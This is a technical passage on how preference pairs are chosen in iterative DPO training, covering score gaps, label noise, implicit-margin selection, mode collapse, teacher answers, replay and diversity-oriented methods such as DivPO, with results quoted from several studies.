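This is strong evidence that a loss based on differences can fail to penalise a destructive change common to both responses. It is weaker evidence about iterative DPO, because the data were fixed, the responses were not near-identical, and standard DPO developed a shift without collapsing, even with three times the training. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how soon each loss stops rewarding a wider margin. DPO adds up log-ratios over the whole response, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a pair of 100-token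 responses reaches a margin of 5, where the weight is only 0.007, once their log-ratios differ by 0.5 per token.

Removing near-identical pairs had mixed effects in one experiment, which suggests that such pairs don't only do harm. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had log-probabilities that differed by at most 3 under the reference model. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly for two Mistral models (9.71% to 9.41% and 24.14% to 23.89%) and rose slightly for two Llama models (4.14% to 4.28% and 32.59% to 32.92%).

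Chen and colleagues then trained on the removed pairs with a different method, which tries small random changes to the output layer and moves towards those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. This raised the win rate by 1.1 to 2.9 points in all four models, although one Mistral model's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.2 to 10.5. The removed pairs therefore did contain usable information. The result is weaker evidence about near-duplicates, because two quite different answers can have almost equal log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the log-probability difference is an imperfect guide to how ambiguous a pair is.

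### Label noise at small gaps

A shrinking score gap can also make the preference labels less accurate. Suppose the judge's score for each answer is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, and the judge correctly orders two answers whose true quality differs by $g$ with probability $\Phi(g/0.71)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

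| True gap | Labels that are correct | Correct minus wrong, per 100 labels | Margin that minimises the average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 84 | 2.46 |
| 1/9 | 56% | 12 | 0.25 |

A ninefold smaller gap, like the one Wang and colleagues measured, would leave the judge only slightly better than chance. Of every 100 pairs, 44 would push the policy the wrong way and cancel most of the effect of the other 56. The best implicit margin would also fall about tenfold, so noisy labels can shrink it even if the texts remain quite different.

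Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers hides the problem, because it also selects for scoring errors. If eight answers are equally good and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap is still 1.42 on average. Many of these pairs would pass a threshold on the measured gap.

Random errors tend to cancel over many pairs, but consistent biases do not. If a judge adds 0.15 to the score of the longer answer, it will never reverse a true gap of 1, but it will reverse a gap of 1/9 whenever the better answer is shorter. As differences in quality shrink, the judge's biases determine more of the labels. This could explain why answers grew longer in *AIPO*, even if the gradient has no fault.

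Wrong labels also persist longer in a loop that resets its reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that noisy preferences distort the policy, and that the distortion carries into the next round when this policy becomes the reference. The weight formula shows one way this happens. Suppose wrong labels have pushed a pair's margin to −2, measured as the better response minus the worse one. With a fixed reference, a correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.88. After a reset, the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5, so the correction is weaker.

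### Why accuracy falls on fresh pairs with a perfect judge

Noisy labels can lower accuracy on fresh pairs, but duplicates lower it even with a perfect judge, because no policy can rank a text above itself. On the remaining pairs, accuracy also depends on the policy's own errors.

The policy's implicit reward only approximates the judge's scores. Suppose that, in the judge's units, it equals the score plus an independent error of 0.5 for each answer. The earlier calculation still applies, with the error now in the policy instead of the judge, so the policy ranks 92% of pairs correctly at a gap of 1 and 56% at a gap of 1/9. If the judge and the policy both make independent errors of this size, they agree on 86% of pairs at the larger gap and 51% at the smaller one.

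This problem is worse when scores have a maximum. As the policy approaches it, the spread of true scores must shrink, but the spread of the policy's errors need not. The policy also generates an answer more often when it scores that answer too highly, so new pairs contain many of its mistakes.

Training on near-identical pairs does little to correct their order. For small changes in the parameters, the implicit margin is approximately

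$$m \approx \beta\,\langle g_w - g_l,\; \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\rangle,$$

with the gradients taken at the reference. For an alike pair, $g_w - g_l$ is short, so the margin is close to zero. Almost all of the change $\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ comes from training on other pairs, and its side effects can easily decide the sign. A policy may therefore rank "Tide & Rye" above "Tide and Rye" because of something it learned from a different prompt, even if the judge has never made a mistake.

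## Whether pairs with large or small score gaps teach more

Close scores make labels unreliable, and near-identical texts weaken the gradient. Pairing the best available answer with the worst, as many training loops do, reduces both problems. Some researchers argue, however, that a policy soon learns to reject obviously bad answers, so later rounds need closer pairs to teach it anything new. Experiments support both positions, partly because some measure the judge's score gap and others measure the implicit margin.

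### Twenty-one ways to pair the same answers

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested a wide range of score gaps in one round of DPO. For each prompt, they sampled 200 answers from the starting model, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They kept seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven answers can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained a separate policy on each. They did this for four starting models, which made 84 policies.

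The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.75% before training.

| Rejected response | Chosen: $\mu-2\sigma$ | $\mu-\sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu+\sigma$ | $\mu+2\sigma$ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 25.42 | 32.22 | 37.72 | 39.20 | 42.63 | 43.11 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | | 29.58 | 38.79 | 44.94 | 48.18 | 48.12 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | | | 31.34 | 43.71 | 47.73 | 47.79 |
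| $\mu$ | | | | 36.00 | 47.81 | 47.69 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | | | | | 34.63 | 38.14 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | | | | | | 25.94 |

The highest win rate, 48.18%, came from pairing an answer that scored two standard deviations above the mean with one that scored two below. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave 43.11%. Pairing the best answer with the one near $\mu+2\sigma$ gave 25.94%, little better than no training. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 200 answers is on average about $2.75\sigma$ above the mean, so the gap in that pair is roughly $0.75\sigma$.

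The column for $\mu+2\sigma$ shows how much gap this model needed. With the chosen response held there, the win rate was about 48% for gaps of two, three and four standard deviations, and it fell to 34.63% for a gap of one. The other models broadly agree about the extremes:

| Starting model | Before training | Best with $\mu+2\sigma$ | $\mu-2\sigma$ with worst | $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ | Best with $\mu-2\sigma$ | Best with worst |
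|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.50 | 10.58 | 9.47 | 19.45 | 19.07 | 16.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 25.94 | 25.42 | 48.18 | 48.12 | 43.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.90 | 7.98 | 8.41 | 18.09 | 19.59 | 15.86 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 19.77 | 17.47 | 32.62 | 34.23 | 33.49 |

Every model did best with a rejected response near $\mu-2\sigma$, but the models differed in how soon a wider gap stopped helping. With the chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$, Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate rose from 26.75% at a gap of two standard deviations to 30.54% at three and 32.62% at four.

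*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which tested a different set of 21 datasets, also found a plateau. Performance after training rose with the average quality difference between chosen and rejected responses until that difference reached about 0.55 on the study's scale, then levelled off.

#### Why the worst answer makes a poor contrast

When each preference pair combines the best and worst sampled answers, sampling more answers makes the pairs more extreme and eventually lowers the win rate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues report win rates of 45.23% with 5 samples, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. Pairing best with worst also gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose losses they plotted, which they interpret as overfitting to outliers.

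They also argue mathematically that the expected distance between the best and worst of $n$ scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and that the DPO loss saturates when this distance is put into it. But the DPO loss contains implicit rewards, not the judge's scores, and the scores would be too close together to saturate it anyway. On the two prompts for which Xiao and colleagues plot the main reward model's scores, the standard deviations are 0.004 and 0.010. With 400 samples, the formula gives a distance of at most 0.07, and the logistic function of 0.07 is 0.52, barely above its value of 0.5 at zero.

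The low training loss suggests a simpler explanation. The worst of 200 answers may be so bad that the policy learns to reject it within a few updates. The pair then has almost no weight, so the policy learns little from it about the difference between a decent answer and a good one.

Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the best of all $n$ answers with the worst of only five, which they use to approximate $\mu-2\sigma$. For normally distributed scores, the worst of five averages $\mu-1.16\sigma$, which is closer to $\mu-\sigma$, but both points worked about equally well for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 400 samples, this rule gave a win rate of 49.1%.

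These results come from a single round that started from a model with varied answers, so they show the harm from small gaps but not how a collapsing run behaves. The distances are also relative to the spread of scores for each prompt, $\sigma$. When a policy has nearly collapsed, $\sigma$ is tiny, and two answers four standard deviations apart may be almost identical.

### How much the chosen response matters

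Pairs with a large score gap usually have a good chosen response, so comparing gaps can easily amount to comparing the quality of the chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the effect of the gap from that of chosen-response quality, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model scoring the responses' quality.

When the score gap stayed roughly constant, improving the chosen responses raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 8.7 points for large gaps (24.3% to 33.0%) and by 7.1 points for small ones (21.3% to 28.4%). When only the rejected responses changed, widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. The study concludes that DPO learns mainly from the qualities of the chosen response.

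Xiao and colleagues' grid supports this for wide gaps. At a constant gap of two standard deviations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 38.79% to 43.71% to 47.81% as the chosen response moved from $\mu$ to $\mu+\sigma$ to $\mu+2\sigma$. At the smallest gaps, however, where the rejected response is almost as good as the chosen one, a better chosen response barely helps DPO. Pairing the best of 200 answers with a close rival gave a win rate of 25.94%, and pairing a very poor answer with the worst gave 25.42%. The other three models show similarly small differences.

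Even the smallest average gap in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may have been too large for gap size to matter. Its responses also came from several models, so two responses with similar scores could still be very different.

#### Where the chosen response comes from

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also gives a theoretical reason why a shrinking gap may be harmless. Suppose an outside source supplies good chosen responses and the current policy writes the rejected ones. If $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight close to one half, so the rejected responses contribute the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the policy's own answers. That average is zero:

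$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

This leaves ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The policy keeps learning from the good answers even as its own answers approach them in quality. In the experiments, this kind of online DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

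The same identity gives a different result when the policy writes both responses. Once the judge can no longer tell them apart, the chosen response is also just a random sample from the policy, so its contribution averages to zero too. Individual updates still move the policy, but in no consistent direction. The study's formula for the DPO optimum leads to the same conclusion. For independently drawn chosen and rejected responses with distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$,

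$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which is just the reference when $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are equal. A shrinking gap is therefore much less of a problem in a loop with an outside supply of good answers than in one that relies on the policy for both.

### Narrowing the gap as training proceeds

In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for closer pairs in later rounds. They wanted to train Mistral-7B on its own answers without using it as a judge, because it gave about 80% of answers the same score, four out of five. Instead, they prompted it to write answers of different quality, asking for one worth ten out of ten as the chosen response and one worth a specified lower score as the rejected response.

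This let them set the gap directly. They argued that a wide gap is useful early on, but that once the policy can separate such pairs, it needs "hard negatives", rejected responses nearly as good as the chosen ones. Over three rounds they raised the score requested for the rejected response from 3 to 5 and then to 7 (the description of the method gives 9 instead of 7). In a comparison run, they kept it at 3.

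| Round | Length-adjusted win rate, gap narrowed | Length-adjusted win rate, gap fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 23.7% |

The final difference of 2.2 points is suggestive, but AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points if every comparison is a simple win or loss. Raising the requested score narrowed the gap, but it probably also made the rejected responses more like the policy's normal answers, which could help regardless of the gap.

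Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that training on a fixed dataset in order from the largest score gap to the smallest worked better than random order. But when they trained Llama-3-8B separately on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the pairs with small gaps gave the lowest win rates. Pairs with small gaps may therefore be useful after easier ones, but poor as the only training data.

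Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, runs DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5 and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from closer pairs. This did better than DPO alone, which shows that the chosen responses were worth imitating. Because fine-tuning ignores the rejected responses, the result doesn't show whether the close comparisons were informative. When a model trains on its own answers, this fine-tuning could speed up mode collapse, because imitating the policy's usual answer makes that answer more common.

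Whether easy pairs stop contributing much to training also depends on the reference model. Under a fixed reference, a pair the policy has already learned keeps its small weight. Resetting the reference to the current policy restores that weight to one half, so the policy uses updates to widen a distinction it already makes. Choosing pairs with smaller score gaps could therefore avoid more wasted training in a loop that resets its reference than in one that keeps it fixed.

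### Selecting pairs by implicit margin

A script can also use implicit margins to look for pairs that the policy has not yet learned to rank, whatever their score gap. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and the score gaps from an outside reward model. In some pairs with large positive implicit margins, the reward model scored the rejected response much higher. Implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did agree closely with each other.

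Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested selecting pairs by implicit margin in an iterative loop. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from a policy based on Llama-3-8B, which can form 28 pairs. Before asking the judge for a label, they picked the pair with the smallest implicit margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. They kept the reference model fixed throughout, so margins did not return to zero between rounds.

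Pairs with small margins worked best and pairs with large margins worst. Over several rounds, the policy trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs gained little or nothing. The policy's ranking matched the judge's on about 55% of the small-margin pairs and 63% of the large-margin ones, so labels for the small-margin pairs gave it more new information. Yang and colleagues also got better results by spending more of the labelling budget in early rounds than in late ones.

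#### What counts as a small margin

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, applied a similar idea to four fixed datasets. They calculated the implicit margins with a separate, already trained model and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. Training on these pairs gave length-adjusted win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random 10%, and about equal to or better than training on the full dataset.

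Qi and colleagues justify their rule by the large weight DPO gives small-margin pairs, but this leaves out the direction of the gradient. Unlike Yang and colleagues' rule, theirs ranks margins by signed value, so a margin of −3 counts as smaller than 0. If the selecting model disagrees with the label on at least a tenth of the pairs, the selected tenth contains only such pairs. Some of them correct a mistake by the model, and others are mislabelled.

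Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example of the second kind. A reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed implicit margin from the score gap gives 11.7, which would make this one of the most attractive pairs in the dataset. They subtract absolute values instead:

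$$M_{AP} = |\text{score gap}| - |\text{implicit margin}|.$$

The mislabelled pair then scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3. A pair scores highly if the judge gives its two responses clearly different scores and the policy's margin between them is still close to zero.

Huang and colleagues scored preference pairs by combining two measures, then trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the top 40%. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates were 2.5 points higher for Llama and 6.2 points higher for Gemma than with a random 40%, and the combined score also beat selection by either measure alone. The Llama model kept improving in a test over several rounds. Every DPO margin was zero before training began, so the researchers had to replace DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token. A loop that resets its reference each round has the same problem whenever it selects pairs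 before training.

#### Reasons for caution

Learning to rank close pairs does not necessarily make a model write better. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with labels showing which of two preferences was stronger. One version was trained on a balanced mix of weak and strong preferences. Another was trained on randomly sampled comparisons, in which strong preferences appeared more often. The balanced version ranked 80% of held-out pairs correctly, and the random version 71%. But when a larger reward model compared their answers with those of a standard DPO model, the balanced version won 57.8% of the time and the random version 62.4%. The researchers suggest that the balanced version overfitted to noisy, weak preferences.

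Choosing pairs carefully may also help only a little in current systems. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) held the prompts, starting model and training budget fixed across online DPO runs and varied only the judge and the rule for choosing pairs. It found little gain over random selection.

### Close scores and copied text

When two answers have similar scores, the policy can learn more from them if their content differs than if they are near-copies. Two careful explanations of a medical test might score 8.0 and 7.8 because one omits a warning. Their gradients differ substantially, and a correct label teaches the policy to include the warning. "Tide and Rye" and "Tide & Rye" might also score 8.0 and 7.8, but the policy can learn almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues narrowed the gap by asking for answers of different quality, which is closer to the first case, whereas in a collapsing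 run the gap narrows because the policy writes the same thing twice.

Selecting the pair with the smallest implicit margin could therefore backfire during mode collapse. Suppose a policy spreads its probability evenly over 20 answers. Two random samples match 5% of the time, but a group of eight contains at least one matching pair about 80% of the time. Two identical answers have an implicit margin of exactly zero, so Yang and colleagues' rule would select identical answers for about 80% of prompts unless the script removed duplicates first. Their policy had presumably not collapsed this far, because the rule worked well.

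Rules that combine the two measures avoid this. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the difference in quality by the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, whereas Huang and colleagues subtract one measure from the other. The table applies both rules to four invented pairs, assuming that the score gap and the implicit margin are on the same scale.

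| Pair | Score gap | Implicit margin | Gap minus margin | Gap times DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference, not yet learned | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.25 |
| Clear difference, already learned | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Different texts, similar quality | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score gap alone cannot separate the first two pairs, and choosing the smallest implicit margin picks the copies. Both combined rules rank the pair with a clear, unlearned difference first and the copies last. They order the middle two pairs differently because multiplication penalises a learned pair more heavily than the other rule does.

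Neither rule compares the texts themselves, so both would also give a score near zero to two quite different bakery names that the judge rates equally and the policy has not yet learned to rank. Training on that pair is worse for the policy than training on a pair of copies, which changes almost nothing. The label is arbitrary, so it makes one of two equally good names less likely for no reason.

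## Keeping chosen and rejected responses apart over many rounds

A rule for selecting pairs can only choose among the answers it is given. Once the policy writes nearly the same answer every time, the training loop needs answers from another source or a way to keep the policy varied. Adding outside answers is easier, but it can hide a collapse instead of preventing it. If a script pairs the policy's usual answer with a bad one from an old model, the score gap stays wide however little the policy varies.

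### Rejected answers from the first model

Wang and colleagues propose Temporal Self-Rewarding, which takes rejected responses from the past and chosen responses from a short-lived "future" model. A round works as follows:

1. The current policy and the initial model (fine-tuned on examples, but not yet on preferences) each write seven answers per prompt. The current policy scores all fourteen.
2. The current policy's best answer becomes the chosen response. The initial model's worst answer becomes the rejected response, unless the current policy's worst answer scored as low or lower.
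3. DPO on these pairs turns a copy of the current policy into the future model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers per prompt, and the current policy scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen response from step 2, it takes its place.
5. DPO on the updated pairs, starting again from the current policy, produces the policy for the next round.

For Llama-3.1-8B, two such rounds gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 29.44%, compared with 19.69% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Both methods used four training runs, since each round of the new method contains two. But the new method needs more sampling, with 21 answers per prompt in each round, or 42 in total, while the baseline would draw 28 if it also took seven per round.

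Wang and colleagues also tested the old rejected answers without the future model. The table lists the win rates by number of training runs.

| Training runs | Ordinary self-rewarding | Old rejected answers only | Old rejected answers and future model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% | |
| 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% | 19.07% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% | |
| 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% | 29.44% |

The old rejected answers account for nearly all of the gain. The future model may add a little, since the full method scores 2.2 points higher than the version without it on the length-adjusted win rate (27.94% against 25.73%) and 1.2 points higher on Arena-Hard. The timing of the gain also fits the explanation. In the first round, the initial model and the current policy are the same, so the old answers only double the number of candidates for rejection, and the win rate barely changes. The advantage appears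 in the second round, once the two models differ.

The gain varies a lot between models. If we compare each method's best round, the win rate rose from 18.14% to 35.90% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 32.91% to 33.66% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's win rate rose from 3.42% to 8.20%, but its length-adjusted win rate barely changed (3.37% against 3.41%).

#### What a gap to an old model teaches

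The chosen response carries information about the current policy because the judge picked it from several current answers, but the rejected response may be one the policy stopped generating long ago. Even so, after a reference reset the pair starts with the same weight as any other.

An extreme case shows what such a comparison teaches by itself. Suppose there is no judge, and the script always prefers a random answer from the current policy $\pi_t$ to a random answer from the initial model $\pi_0$. With the reference reset to $\pi_t$, the formula for the DPO optimum gives

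$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_0} \propto \left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\right)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Training then exaggerates whatever has changed since the start, whether or not the change was an improvement. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 11, so if earlier rounds doubled the odds of one answer over another, another round, if optimised exactly, would bring the total increase to a factor of 2,048.

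In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used DPO to give Qwen3-4B a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In later rounds they always marked the current model's answers as chosen and the initial model's as rejected. The trait grew or held steady in most settings, and in some runs it became extreme. When they restarted each round from the initial weights, the growth mostly disappeared. If each round optimised the objective exactly, the trait would grow even with restarts, so the difference probably arises because real training takes small steps, which add up only if the weights carry over.

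The policy did not collapse immediately. Roe and colleagues measured how widely it spread probability over possible continuations, and this spread at first increased along with the trait. The spread fell in the runs where the text lost coherence.

In Temporal Self-Rewarding, the judge's scores add information about quality, but the pairs still reflect incidental differences between the two models, possibly including length. On AlpacaEval, answers averaged 1,324 characters for the initial model, 1,882 for ordinary self-rewarding and 2,063 for the fully trained Temporal Self-Rewarding policy. With old rejected answers alone, the lead over the baseline shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.8 after length adjustment.

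Old answers cannot restore variety to a collapsed policy. If all seven current answers to the bakery prompt are "Tide and Rye", the judge has nothing to choose between, and preferring that name to an older answer like "Bread Shop" gives the policy no information about "The Salty Crust". Wang and colleagues showed that the two responses in a pair stayed less alike, but they measured similarity between the current policy and an older model. That similarity could stay low even if the current policy wrote the same answer every time.

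A training loop can also use older answers without automatically labelling them as rejected. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a second model, an adversarial explorer, alongside the policy. The method pairs the explorer's answers with those of an earlier policy and obtains a preference label to determine which answer in each pair is chosen.

### Teacher answers and replay

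A stronger model can supply good answers that the policy would not write. Tsai and colleagues studied this in Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its theory frames alignment as a two-player game whose solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The practical version is iterative DPO with a particular way of building pairs.

For each prompt, the policy writes five answers and GPT-4o writes one. GPT-4o then rates all six together from 0 to 6. An answer rated at least 5 can be chosen, and any answer rated at least two points lower can be paired with it as the rejected one. A one-point gap is enough if the policy's answer beats GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to favour its own writing. Each round also reuses old pairs without rating them again, up to 30% of the previous round's training pairs and 15% of those from the round before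 that.

Over three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral-7B. Average answer length grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. A run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours, with generation and training on four A100 GPUs, and replay adds only training time.

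Tsai and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time in a separate set of Llama runs:

| Version | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always chosen | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 37.98% | 38.62% | 4,802 |
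| No replay | 35.00% | 41.61% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the adjusted measure by 6 to 9 points, but most raw win rates hardly moved. The apparent benefit therefore depends heavily on a length correction that nobody has checked for answers this long. The version without replay started from a different checkpoint, and it scored 9.9 adjusted points and 3.5 raw points lower than a full run from that checkpoint. Tsai and colleagues suggest that without old pairs, the policy may return to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalised.

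A teacher keeps chosen and rejected responses apart only while it writes better answers than the policy. In the first round, the Llama policy's answers had an average rating of 3.28, compared with 4.86 for the teacher's. By the third round, the policy's average was 0.26 points higher than the teacher's. Over the same rounds, the average score gap in the selected pairs fell from 4.06 to 2.95 despite a required minimum, though each round used different prompts.

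Labelling answers by their source instead of their quality worked badly in both studies. In Tsai and colleagues' study, always marking the teacher's answer as chosen lowered the adjusted win rate by 8.7 points, probably because the policy's answer was increasingly often the better one. Wang and colleagues similarly marked dataset answers as chosen and the policy's own as rejected. The policy's AlpacaEval win rate never exceeded 7.2%, barely above the 6.0% it had before training.

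#### A wider minimum gap

Raising the minimum score gap is the most direct way to keep responses apart. Tsai and colleagues tried five values, using a separate training script:

| Minimum gap | Selected pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
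| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

The number of pairs fell by 99%, while the win rate moved by at most 2.4 points, with no clear trend. At the batch size of 32, one pass over 1,815 pairs takes about 57 updates. This model may learn about as much from a few very clear pairs as from many ordinary ones. But the sweep changes the gap and the amount of data together, so a benefit from wider gaps could have offset a loss from fewer pairs.

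These results all come from single runs, and Tsai and colleagues treat differences of a few points as suggestive. A larger problem is that GPT-4o wrote the teacher answers, rated the candidates, served as the opponent and judged the final comparison. A policy trained without GPT-4o's answers may have scored lower only because it sounded less like GPT-4o. Replay could benefit from the same bias. GPT-4o's answer was the chosen response in 51% of new pairs in the first round but only 28% in the third, so replaying old pairs brings more of its writing back into training.

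### Choosing rare good answers

Unlike adding answers from other models, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes which of its own answers the policy learns to favour. It does this through its rule for selecting preference pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of answers and score them with a reward model. Answers within $\rho$ per cent of the score range from the top may be chosen, and answers within $\rho$ per cent from the bottom may be rejected. The method pairs the most unusual answer in the top group with the most typical answer in the bottom group, and trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

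Suppose the policy gives these answers to the bakery prompt, with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Tide and Rye" | 8 | 0.30 |
| "The Salty Crust" | 7 | 0.02 |
| "Harbour Loaf" | 6 | 0.10 |
| "The Bakery" | 4 | 0.15 |
| "Bread Shop" | 3 | 0.05 |

Best-against-worst selection pairs "Tide and Rye" with "Bread Shop", which makes the most common name even more common. At $\rho = 30\%$, scores of 6.5 and above count as good and scores of 4.5 and below as poor, so DivPO pairs "The Salty Crust" with "The Bakery". This reduces the score gap from 5 to 3, but it moves probability towards a good answer that the policy rarely generates.

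Lanchantin and colleagues measured how unusual an answer is in three ways: by its probability under the policy, by how often its words appear in the other answers, and by asking a large language model to pick the most and least diverse answers. Calculating the probability takes almost no compute. But summing log-probabilities over a whole answer makes longer answers look rarer, so a script that does this would need to correct for length when scoring open-ended text.

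#### Results on names and stories

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated fictional people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The researchers drew 10,000 outputs from each trained model and calculated the number of distinct values for each attribute as a share of valid outputs. Averaged over the three attributes, this share was 24.1% before training, 20.4% after DPO on a fixed dataset, 8.5% after online DPO and 54.1% after online DivPO with word frequencies. Online DivPO's average score from a separate reward model was 0.141, compared with 0.139 for online DPO, and 99.8% of its outputs were valid.

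The paper's figure of 45.6% more diversity is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the share of distinct values was more than six times as high. All valid outputs received the same reward, so the pairs used to teach diversity had a score gap of zero. To preserve quality, the training set also included pairs that matched a valid output with an invalid one.

Story writing showed a clearer cost. The models first produced five keywords for each title. With $\rho = 30\%$, the keywords were 74.6% more diverse than with DPO, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. The untrained Llama model then turned each set of keywords into a one-paragraph story, with 16 stories per title:

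| Source of keywords | Distinct words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 10\%$ | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 20\%$ | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 30\%$ | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 50\%$ | 921 | 0.1528 |

For full stories, none of these settings beats the untrained model on both quality and vocabulary. At 10%, DivPO keeps about half of DPO's gain in quality and recovers about half of the lost vocabulary. From 20% upwards, it uses more distinct words than the untrained model but scores slightly lower on quality. The keyword and persona results were better.

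#### Soft labels for equally good answers

DivPO still requires a winner when two answers are equally good. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces that arbitrary choice with a target ratio. If the reference model gives successful answers $u$ and $v$ probabilities in the ratio $R$, the target for the trained model is $R^\alpha$. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.5, a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. For pairs of a success and a failure, the loss is the same as in DPO.

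The loss on a pair of successful answers has its minimum at a finite margin, so training stops changing the margin once it reaches that value. With exact training and a reference model that is reset each round, a probability ratio of 4 between two successful answers would fall to 2, then 1.41, then 1.19. Repeated rounds would therefore even out the probabilities of successful answers instead of concentrating probability on one.

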